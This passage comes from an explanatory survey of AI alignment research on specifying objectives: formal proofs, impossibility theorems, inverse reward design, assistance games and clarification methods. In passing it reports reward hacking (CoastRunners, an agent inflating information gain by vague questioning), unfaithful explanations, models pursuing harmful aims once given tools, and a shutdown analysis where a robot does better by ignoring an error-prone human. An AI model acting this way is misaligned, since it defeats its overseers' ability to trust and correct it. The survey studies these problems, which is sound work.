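His example is a program that splits a number C into factors. The specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets it, enters 14 and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, but the next version could return −1 and −14. If the programmer then requires whole numbers greater than 1, no program can meet the specification when C is 13. Each version is precise, and a proof about any of them could be flawless.

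A formal proof cannot establish that a specification means what its author intended, because that claim is not a formula in the proof system. In the turnstile proof, W, S ⊢ R, the requirement R is already written in symbols, and whether those symbols express what the zoo wanted depends on facts about the zoo that are outside the proof. Someone could add a second formula, R′, to represent the zoo's wishes and prove that R and R′ are equivalent, but that proof would not show that R′ expresses those wishes.

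Thule's designers worked from a model of the world that left out radar reflections from the moon, so a proof or simulation based on that model would have left them out too. James Fetzer pointed out in 1988 that a proof about an abstract program also cannot guarantee what a physical computer will do when it runs the program, since a chip can fail. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

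Smith accepts that attempting a proof is useful because it forces people to state their assumptions and often exposes mistakes. But even a refrigerator is hard to specify fully. A contract might require an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a power limit and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, as could a refrigerator that flings projectiles when opened. A good refrigerator would fail them if its owner put a running toaster inside. Buyers and manufacturers rely on common sense to exclude such cases.

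### Squeezing an informal notion

De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) quote a question that the logician J. Barkley Rosser asks of someone offering a precise definition to replace his vague feeling for logical correctness: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" Logicians have an answer for one important notion.

Informally, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever the argument is about. "All whales are mammals; Moby is a whale; so Moby is a mammal" stays valid if we replace "whale" with "teapot" throughout. Logicians have two formal substitutes for this idea. An argument is derivable (D) if someone can reach its conclusion from its premises using a fixed list of rules. It is model-valid (M) if no model makes its premises true and its conclusion false, where a model is a set of objects together with an interpretation of the argument's non-logical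 words.

Neither substitute obviously matches informal validity (V). The list of rules might be too short. There might also be too few models, because mathematicians reason about collections too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. An argument might have no counterexample among the models and still fail for one of those collections.

In 1967 Georg Kreisel showed that neither problem arises for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". His reasoning is now known as a squeezing argument:

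1. If an argument is derivable, it is valid (D ⇒ V), because each rule plainly preserves truth.
2. If an argument is valid, it is model-valid (V ⇒ M), because a model with true premises and a false conclusion would be a counterexample.
3. If an argument is model-valid, it is derivable (M ⇒ D). This is Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem.

Together these give D ⇒ V ⇒ M ⇒ D, so the informal notion applies to exactly the same arguments as the two formal ones.

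Kreisel's argument is an exception to the claim that nobody can show a formal definition to be the right one. But only its third step is a theorem. The first two are judgements about the informal notion, and almost everyone who understands that notion accepts them. Smith's point about the limits of a formal proof therefore still holds, although combining a proof with such judgements can sometimes show that a definition is right.

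The method needs an undisputed sufficient condition, an undisputed necessary condition and a proof that the two coincide. Even in logic, the proof may not exist. It follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no usable list of sound rules captures all the valid arguments of second-order logic, which can generalise about properties as well as objects. Both conditions are still available there, but D and M do not coincide.

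A sufficient condition for harm is easy to find, such as killing a healthy person who wants to live. A natural candidate for a necessary condition is that someone ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Many cases meet the second condition but not the first. For example, someone who opens a better café across the street makes the owner of the old one worse off, and people disagree about whether that is harm. The necessary condition is also open to dispute. If a second killer would have shot the victim at the same moment anyway, the first killer did not leave the victim worse off but surely harmed them. No theorem shows that any sufficient condition for harm coincides with a necessary one.

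Two conditions can still be useful when some cases fall between them. A developer could prohibit clearly harmful cases, permit clearly harmless ones and refer the rest to a person.

### Rules for applying rules

Open texture suggests that adding definitions cannot close the gap completely, because a new kind of case can always arise. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a more general argument, which applies even to arithmetic.

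A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely replies that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could give him a further rule about what "the same way" means, but the pupil would have to apply that rule too, and could misapply it just as sincerely.

Saul Kripke gave the problem a sharper form in 1982. He defined an operation ⊕ by

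x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their past answers fit both + and ⊕, a function that matches + for those numbers but differs for some larger ones. Kripke asked what makes it true that they meant +. They might say that they were counting two heaps together, but "count" could also have a strange reading that differs from the normal one in cases they have never met.

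Definitions in written specifications also rely on words that need interpretation. A company could clarify "do not message customers without human approval" by defining a customer as a person who has placed an order. Once software agents start placing orders for their owners, someone has to decide whether the agent or its owner placed the order, and defining "placed" would introduce more words to interpret.

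This regress does not arise in running code, because a computer has to do something definite. If the program looks up each address in a table of customers, it immediately classifies a software agent's address, even though nobody at the company has considered whether a software agent counts as a customer. Formalisation therefore determines what the program will do in a new case without settling whether that is correct.

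Wittgenstein did not conclude that rules are meaningless, because he thought people usually follow a rule without interpreting it. They learn a practice, as they learn to follow signposts, and go on as others who share it do. This is a good reply for most cases. Police officers, for example, enforce speed limits without a definition of "vehicle" that covers every conceivable machine. Language models seem to learn some of these practices too. Ahmed and colleagues' judge models agreed on how to apply the rule of "about one sentence", although "about" has no definition.

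The reply leaves two difficulties. First, practice does not settle every case, as Waismann's resurrected cat shows. Second, where practice does settle a case, the answer helps only if someone who shares the practice checks. Anyone who understood racing could have seen that the CoastRunners boat was not winning, but the agent was trained only on points.

### Contracts and the background they rely on

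Economists and lawyers have studied a similar gap in contracts between people. The agreement "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or a delivery of rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete for many of the same reasons as contracts. The people who write them cannot foresee everything, and covering what they can foresee may take more work than it is worth. Some things that matter are impossible to verify or describe unambiguously. People also leave gaps deliberately when they expect to have better information later.

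Specifying only the parts of an objective that are easy to measure can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on teachers' pay. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can be better, even though it rewards neither test scores nor creative problem-solving. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its designers have no reliable way to reward cooperation with other drivers.

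Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts, employers and ordinary decency supply unwritten terms. Suppose a robot and a human mover both have to carry boxes across a room, and neither the robot's reward nor the mover's contract mentions a vase that later appears in the way. The robot knocks the vase over, while the mover walks around it because of an unwritten term against breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need a similar source of norms outside the reward.

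"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" holds that programming the norms into a robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For a robot carrying boxes past a vase, a rule against breaking vases would be wrong if the boxes contained equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, but it might be right again if the vase were sacred to those patients. The robot would need to work out what people in that place would expect, as a human mover does.

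In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied to the economic argument by showing that, under certain conditions, people can do as well without describing future events as they could by describing them all.

Suppose a company hires a workshop to make a part next year for a machine that the company has not designed yet. Nobody can describe the part today, but both sides know that the right part will be worth $100 to the company and cost $60 to make, and that any other part will be worthless. Their contract can set a price of $80 and a procedure for identifying the part later. Next year, one side reports which part is right. The other side can challenge the report only by accepting a deal that would lose it money if the report were true. With suitable fines, both sides do best by being honest, and a court can enforce the procedure without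 knowing anything about machine parts.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Both parties must know in advance what the possible payoffs are and how likely each is, even though they cannot describe the events that will produce them. Once those events occur, both must be able to observe and describe them. They must also reason correctly about the fines. Oliver Hart and John Moore also showed in the same year that if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, even the best contract may achieve little in a sufficiently complex environment.

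AI developers would struggle to meet these conditions. They would need to know how much good or harm could come from events they cannot imagine. They would also need to see what the system had done, but the evaluator reads the same "backup finished" log whether or not the files are safe. Fines work only on an agent whose reaction to them is predictable, and nobody knows a trained model's goals well enough to be sure how it would react.

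Maskin and Tirole show that a contract does not have to fail just because the parties cannot describe the future. Their contract succeeds by specifying how the parties will settle the details after the event, so it is not an example of an objective that is complete from the start.

### A theorem about specifying harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let O be the true answer to whether a randomly chosen case is harmful, and let I be the information that the specification gives about it. H(O) is the uncertainty about the true answer before consulting the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) is the amount by which consulting it reduces that uncertainty. Young's theorem is that

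I(O;I) < H(O)

whenever harm is "external" to the specification. The specification then always leaves some uncertainty.

By definition, mutual information is

I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I),

where H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains after consulting the specification. Rearranging gives

H(O) − I(O;I) = H(O|I).

The gap in the theorem is therefore the remaining uncertainty. It is zero exactly when the specification determines whether each case that occurs is harmful.

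Suppose half of all cases are harmful, so that H(O) is 1 bit. If the specification gives the wrong verdict on 10 percent of the harmful cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones, H(O|I) is about 0.47 bits and the specification supplies the other 0.53 bits. The mathematics also allows a specification whose verdicts are always right, in which case H(O|I) is zero and the specification supplies the whole bit.

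Young rules out the case H(O|I) = 0 in the first step of the proof, which states that because O is external to the system, it contains information that is not in I. This means that H(O|I) is greater than zero, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. Being external is not enough to justify that step. A written record of a chess position is external to the board, but a complete record determines where every piece is.

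Young also writes that formal verification can reduce H(O|I) but cannot eliminate H(O) − I(O;I), which treats these as different quantities, although they are equal. The proposal to measure H(O) by how much people disagree about which cases are harmful is also a problem. If everyone agreed that a particular half of the cases were harmful, there would be no disagreement, but H(O) would still be 1 bit.

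The examples are more persuasive than the theorem. A hospital may have to choose between treating one patient with severe injuries and five with moderate injuries, and people who know all the medical facts can disagree about which choice does less harm. But this example conflicts with the theorem's assumption that O assigns a true answer to every case. If there is no settled answer, people have not agreed on the concept that the specification should match, which is the difficulty Jacobs and Wallach described for fairness.

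Marklund and colleagues also use mutual information, but to study how much information a specified reward must contain about the true one for an agent to be safe. Their lower bound depends partly on how reliably an agent that knew its environment could bring about any given outcome. The bound does not assume its conclusion, as Young's theorem does, but it does assume that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about any other. Human values are more regular. Someone who does not want a broken left arm almost certainly does not want a broken right one, so a designer may be able to convey a lot with a short description.

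### Limits on checking programs

Other impossibility results come from the theory of computation. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

"Never outputs UNSAFE" is a property of this kind. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program has it. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P with its output hidden, then outputs UNSAFE if P finishes. Q never outputs UNSAFE if and only if P runs forever. By checking Q, the algorithm could therefore determine whether any given program P eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

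The goal in this proof took only three words to state, but no algorithm can check every possible program against it. Checking a particular program may be easy, and developers can write programs in ways that make it easier, as Jackson and Zave did for the turnstile. The theorem also does not apply directly to a neural network that takes inputs of limited length and always answers in a fixed number of steps. In principle, someone could test every input to such a network, although there may be far too many to test in practice.

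In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) shows that verifying that a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete in this more practical setting. No known method solves every case of a coNP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For the proof, Yao takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and constructs a policy that outputs "Safe" when the formula is true and "Unsafe" when it is false. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and checking that is a standard hard problem.

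The goal is simple to state here too. Yao defines harm as a function that assigns a number to each output, with zero meaning safe, and the proof takes this function as given. The hard part is finding out whether the policy ever produces a harmful output.

The result also depends on a very strict standard, under which a single bad input makes the policy unsafe. With 30 variables there are about a billion possible inputs, so random tests would probably miss a single bad one. But if the policy failed on at least 1 percent of inputs, 459 random tests would reveal a failure with at least 99 percent probability. Yao agrees that people can verify error rates of around 1 percent, but argues that powerful AI will need rates nearer one in a billion.

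Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that capable systems will seek out the rare situations in which their safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But coNP-completeness concerns the policies that are hardest to check, and an attacker's choice of inputs does not make an easily checked policy hard to check.

Yao also claims that the networks that are safe by a fixed margin have zero volume among all possible networks, so training would almost never find one. But Yao assumes in the proof that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters, which means that a network whose margin is larger than required stays safe under any small enough change. If one such network exists, the safe networks around it have positive volume, which contradicts the claim. In Yao's own simulation, which used a looser standard of safety, only 186 of 50,000 random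 policies (0.372 percent) qualified, but random sampling would almost certainly find none in a set with zero volume.

Yao's one argument about stating a goal starts from the premise that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task. Yao argues that teaching a system a safety rule would take a comprehensive set of examples, and that producing that set would require the complete rule. The last step does not follow, because a parent can point out dogs to a child without being able to define a dog. Like Kripke's strange addition, the argument does show that a finite set of examples leaves other cases undecided.

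*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes related work by Szasz, who argues that for open-ended tasks, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system's behaviour achieves what people intended. As with Rice's theorem, the goal may still be possible to state. For example, "this program eventually stops" is a precise statement, even though no algorithm can determine whether it is true of every program. But undecidability does limit formal objectives that a machine has to compute. A developer who wants to reward programs for eventually stopping has to use a proxy, such as stopping within an hour, which excludes programs that stop later.

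The choice of formal language can also matter. Spizzirri cites a proof by Alur and colleagues that some goals with no time limit, written in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about what happens over time), have no equivalent in discounted rewards, which give less weight to later events. Temporal logic can express the goal "Never let the reservoir run dry", which applies equally to tomorrow and the distant future. With a discount of 1 percent a day, however, a drought 1,000 days away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth as much as one today.

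### Behaviour and preferences

Instead of writing an objective, a developer could have a system infer it from what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour is not enough. People make mistakes, so any explanation of their behaviour has two parts: a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which represents how they turn wants into actions. The pair fits the person's behaviour π if

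p(R) = π.

Suppose a student with an exam next week watches television every evening. Many pairs fit.

| What the student wants (R) | How the student chooses (p) |
|---|---|
| To pass the exam, and some entertainment | Gives too much weight to immediate pleasure |
| To watch television | Always picks the best option |
| To avoid television | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | Watches television out of habit, whatever the reward |

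A system that accepts the first explanation might hide the remote control, while one that accepts the second would queue up another episode. Watching the student for longer would not help, because the ambiguity remains even if the system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Any reward function fits the person's behaviour if the planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

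Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Since a pair has to reproduce the person's behaviour, it cannot be much simpler than that behaviour. The pairs in the last three rows of the table add almost nothing to a description of what the student does. The pair in the first row must also specify which actions are mistakes, so its program is probably longer. A preference for simplicity may therefore favour the absurd explanations.

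It also cannot tell a reasonable explanation from its exact opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the reversed pair fits equally well at the cost of two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. Their conclusion applies to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has managed to define exactly.

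People still judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Most would accept the first explanation of the student's behaviour, especially if the student regretted it afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which concern what counts as a want or a mistake and cannot come from observation alone. They think a few simple ones might be enough for a machine to make such judgements.

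The theorem therefore shows that a developer has to choose some assumptions before the data can reveal people's preferences, not that those preferences are unknowable. One possible assumption is that people's regrets are a good guide to their mistakes, but it would mislead a system if the student expressed regret only to please a parent. No amount of behavioural data can confirm the assumption, because expressing regret is also behaviour.

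### The argument against fixing a specification

Spizzirri combines several of these difficulties and concludes, unlike Yao, that the problem is closing a specification. A closed specification is fixed, so it no longer changes in response to the process it governs.

Spizzirri gives three reasons why formalisation cannot close the gap completely. First, facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose. Second, human values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, an idea Spizzirri takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, so no single formula can rank every outcome correctly. Third, an AI system that many people use will change the world until the concepts in its specification no longer fit. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent by rewarding clear explanations. If it later learns to write clear explanations that do not reflect how it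 reached its answers, "transparent" could mean either that its explanations are clear or that they are faithful to its reasoning, and the training never distinguished the two.

Each problem has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another when the specification is closed. For instance, a developer who keeps several objectives instead of one formula still needs a method for choosing between them, and data about people's past choices cannot justify that method.

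Spizzirri considers regular updates an improvement but not a solution, because the system pursues a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri instead proposes an "open specification", in which the system's values form and change through continual interaction with people, as do the concepts it uses to understand them. Fixed specifications would remain adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

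Regular updates may be enough. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, updating an incomplete proxy guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough and does not interfere. A powerful autonomous system may not meet those conditions, but the problem would then come from its speed and its influence over people. A system that learns its values by interacting with people could influence them too.

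The line between fixed and open is also less sharp than the argument requires. A law that demands "reasonable care" can keep the same wording for a century while courts change what counts as reasonable. Similarly, an instruction for a robot to follow the current norms wherever it is working could stay the same while its application changed with those norms.

Systems without fixed specifications also face conflicts between values. Any system that acts has to choose between liberty and equality when they conflict. Spizzirri concedes that this is true of an open system, and claims only that its choices would depend on context and could be revised.

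The evidence does not yet show whether open specification works better than current methods. Spizzirri cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues in which models that behaved well in ordinary tests pursued harmful aims once they had tools and more independence. This supports the worry about current methods, but the study did not compare them with open specification. In Yao's proof, the difficulty of verification comes from the policy under examination and would return after every revision of the specification, so the proof does not support Spizzirri's claim that the difficulty comes from the specification being fixed.

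Spizzirri calls the theory an "empirical wager". A closed system that stayed aligned as its abilities and independence grew would refute it. Spizzirri thinks the strongest objection is that "open specification" may be only a placeholder for a solution. Later papers in the same research programme are supposed to supply the design.

An open system would also be difficult to oversee. Spizzirri accepts that its values might drift or be manipulated, and that it would be at least as hard to verify as a closed one. If a system revised its concept of consent, an overseer would have to decide whether it had learned something or found a convenient excuse. To decide, the overseer would need a standard of consent that the system cannot revise, and Spizzirri leaves open whether overseers can have one without closing the specification again.

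## Treating the stated objective as evidence of what was meant

A developer who cannot write a complete objective can build a system that treats the written one as evidence of what they meant. The system estimates the probabilities of a range of objectives the developer might have had in mind, and allows for the remaining uncertainty when it acts. Behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, so every method of this kind has to assume something about how people turn what they want into formulas, requests or actions.

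### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so her reward function favours a quick journey and penalises grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function gives lava no penalty, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

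Their method assumes that a designer's proxy probably leads to good behaviour in the environment she designed it for. It assumes nothing about how the proxy performs elsewhere. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice's proxy gives to each kind of terrain, and w* the weights that would express what she wants. The probability that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × V(w̃, w*)),

where V(w̃, w*) is the expected true reward, according to w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The number β represents her skill as a designer. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and as β rises she becomes more likely to pick the best one. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get a probability the robot divides by the total for all the proxies she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w*:

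P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*) × P(w*),

where P(w*) is the probability that the robot gave to w* before it received the proxy.

### The lava example in numbers

In an invented version, the robot loses 1 point per step, and Alice's training yard has two routes to the target. The short route takes four steps, two of them on grass, and the long route takes six steps, all on dirt. At first the robot considers a penalty of 0 or 3 points for a grass square equally likely, and values of −20, 0 or +20 points for a lava square equally likely. Alice can write a proxy that ignores grass, which would send the robot along the short route, or one that penalises grass, which would send it along the long route, and she writes the one that penalises grass.

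If she didn't mind grass, the long route would be worth −6 to her and the short one −4. With β = 1, the probability that she would write this proxy is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.12. If she wanted a penalty of 3, the short route would be worth −10, and the probability would be e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.98. The robot can therefore be about 89 percent sure that she dislikes grass, since 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12) ≈ 0.89.

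The robot learns nothing about lava because the training yard had none. The value of lava therefore affects neither route, and each of its three possible values keeps a probability of one third. Doubling β makes the robot 98 percent sure about grass but doesn't change the probabilities for lava.

Now the robot enters a yard where the direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a detour over dirt takes seven.

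| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −7 |
| 0 | −4 | −7 |
| +20 | 16 | −7 |
| Average | −4 | −7 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward function still chooses the direct route if it maximises the average score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan cautiously. The robot samples reward functions from its posterior (the probabilities after Bayes' rule) and picks the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest. The detour's worst score is −7 and the direct route's is −24, so the robot takes the detour.

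The detour around the unfamiliar squares loses 3 points if they turn out to be harmless and 23 if they are worth +20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. An overseer reading its log would see a detour in both cases and could not tell from the route whether the robot had avoided gold or lava. The researchers expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the main way to resolve such doubts.

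### What the robot can and cannot recover

In simulated grid worlds, the cautious robot avoided lava far more often than one that took the proxy literally. It also coped with a kind of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but later one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. The proxy used only one of the sensors. Because a proxy based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, the robot did not rely on that choice and went to a target that both sensors identified.

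In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. Its candidate reward functions still included some that penalised lava-like measurements, and it mostly avoided the lava. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the planner used the labels.

The true reward, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates. If the robot in the invented example recorded only steps and grass, every candidate would score the direct route at −4. The robot would cross the lava, and its records would show no sign of uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the inference also assumes knowledge of the set of proxies the designer was choosing from and the behaviour each would produce. That assumption fails if the designer misjudged how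 the robot would respond to her formula.

Large language models make some of these gaps less likely. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a beautiful house of cards. Google's Gemini can now infer that the owner probably cares about it. She is now concerned that developers still have no dependable way to turn such knowledge into a training objective. She says asking the model directly is promising, but rewording a moral question can still reverse its answer.

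### Assistance games

Alice writes her formula once and leaves. In an assistance game, the human stays and the machine keeps learning. The two take actions in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ is a description of the goal that only the human knows. Researchers also call this framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The machine earns nothing for a high rating as such, so it has no direct incentive to make its work look better than it is. It does have an incentive to find out θ.

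Take the instruction "delete old backups and logs". Suppose an agent is 80 percent sure that the user wants every log gone. Doing what the user wants is worth 10, doing the other thing is worth 0, and answering a question costs the user 1. If deletion is permanent, acting at once is worth 8 on average and asking first is worth 9, so the agent should ask. At 95 percent certainty, acting is worth 9.5 and the question is a waste of time. If the user can restore the files afterwards at a cost of 1, acting is worth

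0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8,

and the agent should go ahead even at 80 percent.

The same reasoning can make a machine accept being switched off. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent of this kind interprets the human's decision to shut it down as evidence that being off has the higher reward. Suppose a robot's plan has a 75 percent chance of being worth 5 and a 25 percent chance of being worth −10, while being off is worth 0. Going ahead is worth 1.25 on average. Deferring to a human who knows whether the plan is good, and stops it only if it is bad, is worth 3.75 on average.

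That advantage shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. If the human gives the wrong command with probability e, deferring is worth 3.75 − 6.25e, and once e exceeds 0.4 the robot does better by ignoring the command. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a CIRL agent shuts down whenever a vigilant human would want it to. Two of them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed, and an overseer can seldom be sure of either.

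### Attempts at scale

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, and the pair gain a point for each correct block change and lose a point for each incorrect one.

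An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, barely helped. It didn't know the blueprint and mostly placed wrong blocks early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so it can place the blocks itself. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, and a separate search procedure that uses those predictions to choose what to do.

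The assistant also needed a model of how people build. Simulated builders that only maximised reward were much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. The best one combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. With this builder, the assistant placed about 26 percent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

Real people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They liked that after someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove others like them. People's corrections are also useful to an overseer because each one marks a point where the assistant had misjudged the goal.

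The blueprint defined success exactly, which is seldom possible outside a game. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge, from a written description of each task, whether the assistant had completed it. The judge would still give a lower score to an assistant that fooled the simulated user. But the judge's score would then be the formal objective, and any errors the judge made would be part of it.

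*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and start without a shared language. Its algorithms let them approach about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

### Counting questions

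*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the ask-or-act calculation to language models. In its method, REVOIR, a model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On ADAPT, a test of household tasks in which users have unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percent better than a policy of always asking. Language models played the users, so these figures may not carry over to people.

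Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, and they were poor at adjusting to whether a question would help. An overseer should therefore not take a drop in questions as a sign that a model understands its users better.

A rising number can also be misleading. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for the information it drew from a simulated user. The user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of the hidden goal whenever the agent vaguely asked for more details, and the agent learned to repeat such requests. The researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user. A record of which action each answer changed would be harder to inflate than a count of questions.

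### Expectation Alignment

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer understands the training environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, drop that assumption. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor confuses the two switches and rewards the robot for pressing the wrong one, so the robot ends up in the unsafe state.

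Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some such cases no single reward function produces the expected result both in the world as the supervisor imagines it and in the real one. Their example depends on defining rewards over actions. The robot cannot act once it reaches an end state, so it cannot be rewarded for being there. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work in both worlds. But, as they point out, people often reward a method as well as a result. A mistaken belief about the method then becomes part of the objective.

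Their alternative is to recover the user's expectations, meaning the states that the user wants the robot to reach or avoid. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Work out which plans would be optimal under the written reward if the user's beliefs were true.
2. Mark every state that none of these plans reaches as possibly forbidden, and every state that all of them reach as a possible goal.
3. Using an accurate model of the world, search for a plan that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals.
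4. If there is no such plan, ask the user about the states that stand in the way, update the two lists and search again.

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a ward, but the lift is broken and the only other route crosses the kitchen. Every plan the user would expect uses the lift and avoids the kitchen, so the robot asks whether each of these is required. If the kitchen is forbidden, the robot can report that it has no acceptable route.

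Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with grids from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12. It asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, far fewer than one per state, and took under four minutes on average even on the largest grid. A modified form of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. That version could not ask questions and did not calculate a posterior, so the comparison is weak evidence against full inverse reward design.

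Mechergui and Sreedharan say that their own method never violates an expectation. As printed, however, the condition for goal states requires only that the robot visit them with a frequency of at least zero, which every plan satisfies. The guarantee requires a small positive minimum. It also requires truthful answers and an accurate description of the user's beliefs, which the algorithm receives as an input. Each question is about a particular state, so an overseer can check later whether the robot respected the answer.

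### Language models and hidden goals

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tried a similar task with language models. In their example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

In the experiments, four models received a true description of a planning problem, the user's mistaken version of it, and the plan the user expected. They had to list all the user's goals, including some that the researchers had hidden. No model asked a question unless told to, although the prompts called for an immediate answer. Qwen3.5-27B did best. With one prompt, it found 75 percent of the hidden goals in a planetary rover domain and got the hidden set exactly right in 56 percent of cases. In a satellite domain, the figures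 were 55 and 15 percent.

Some models also invented goals. In 82 percent of problems about stacking blocks, Mistral's answers included at least one goal that the user did not have. When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first, performance improved greatly in some domains but not in all. Another language model, which had the full list of goals, answered these questions, and real users may know less about what they want.

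### A wrong model of the human

A system that infers goals can misread clear evidence if its model of the person is wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns stacking blocks. Two blocks remain, and there are two possible shapes. The first needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

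The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wanted the first shape would always place a block at the side, while someone who wanted the second would do so half the time. A side block therefore doubles the odds of the first shape. If b is the robot's initial probability for that shape, the new probability is at most

2b / (1 + b).

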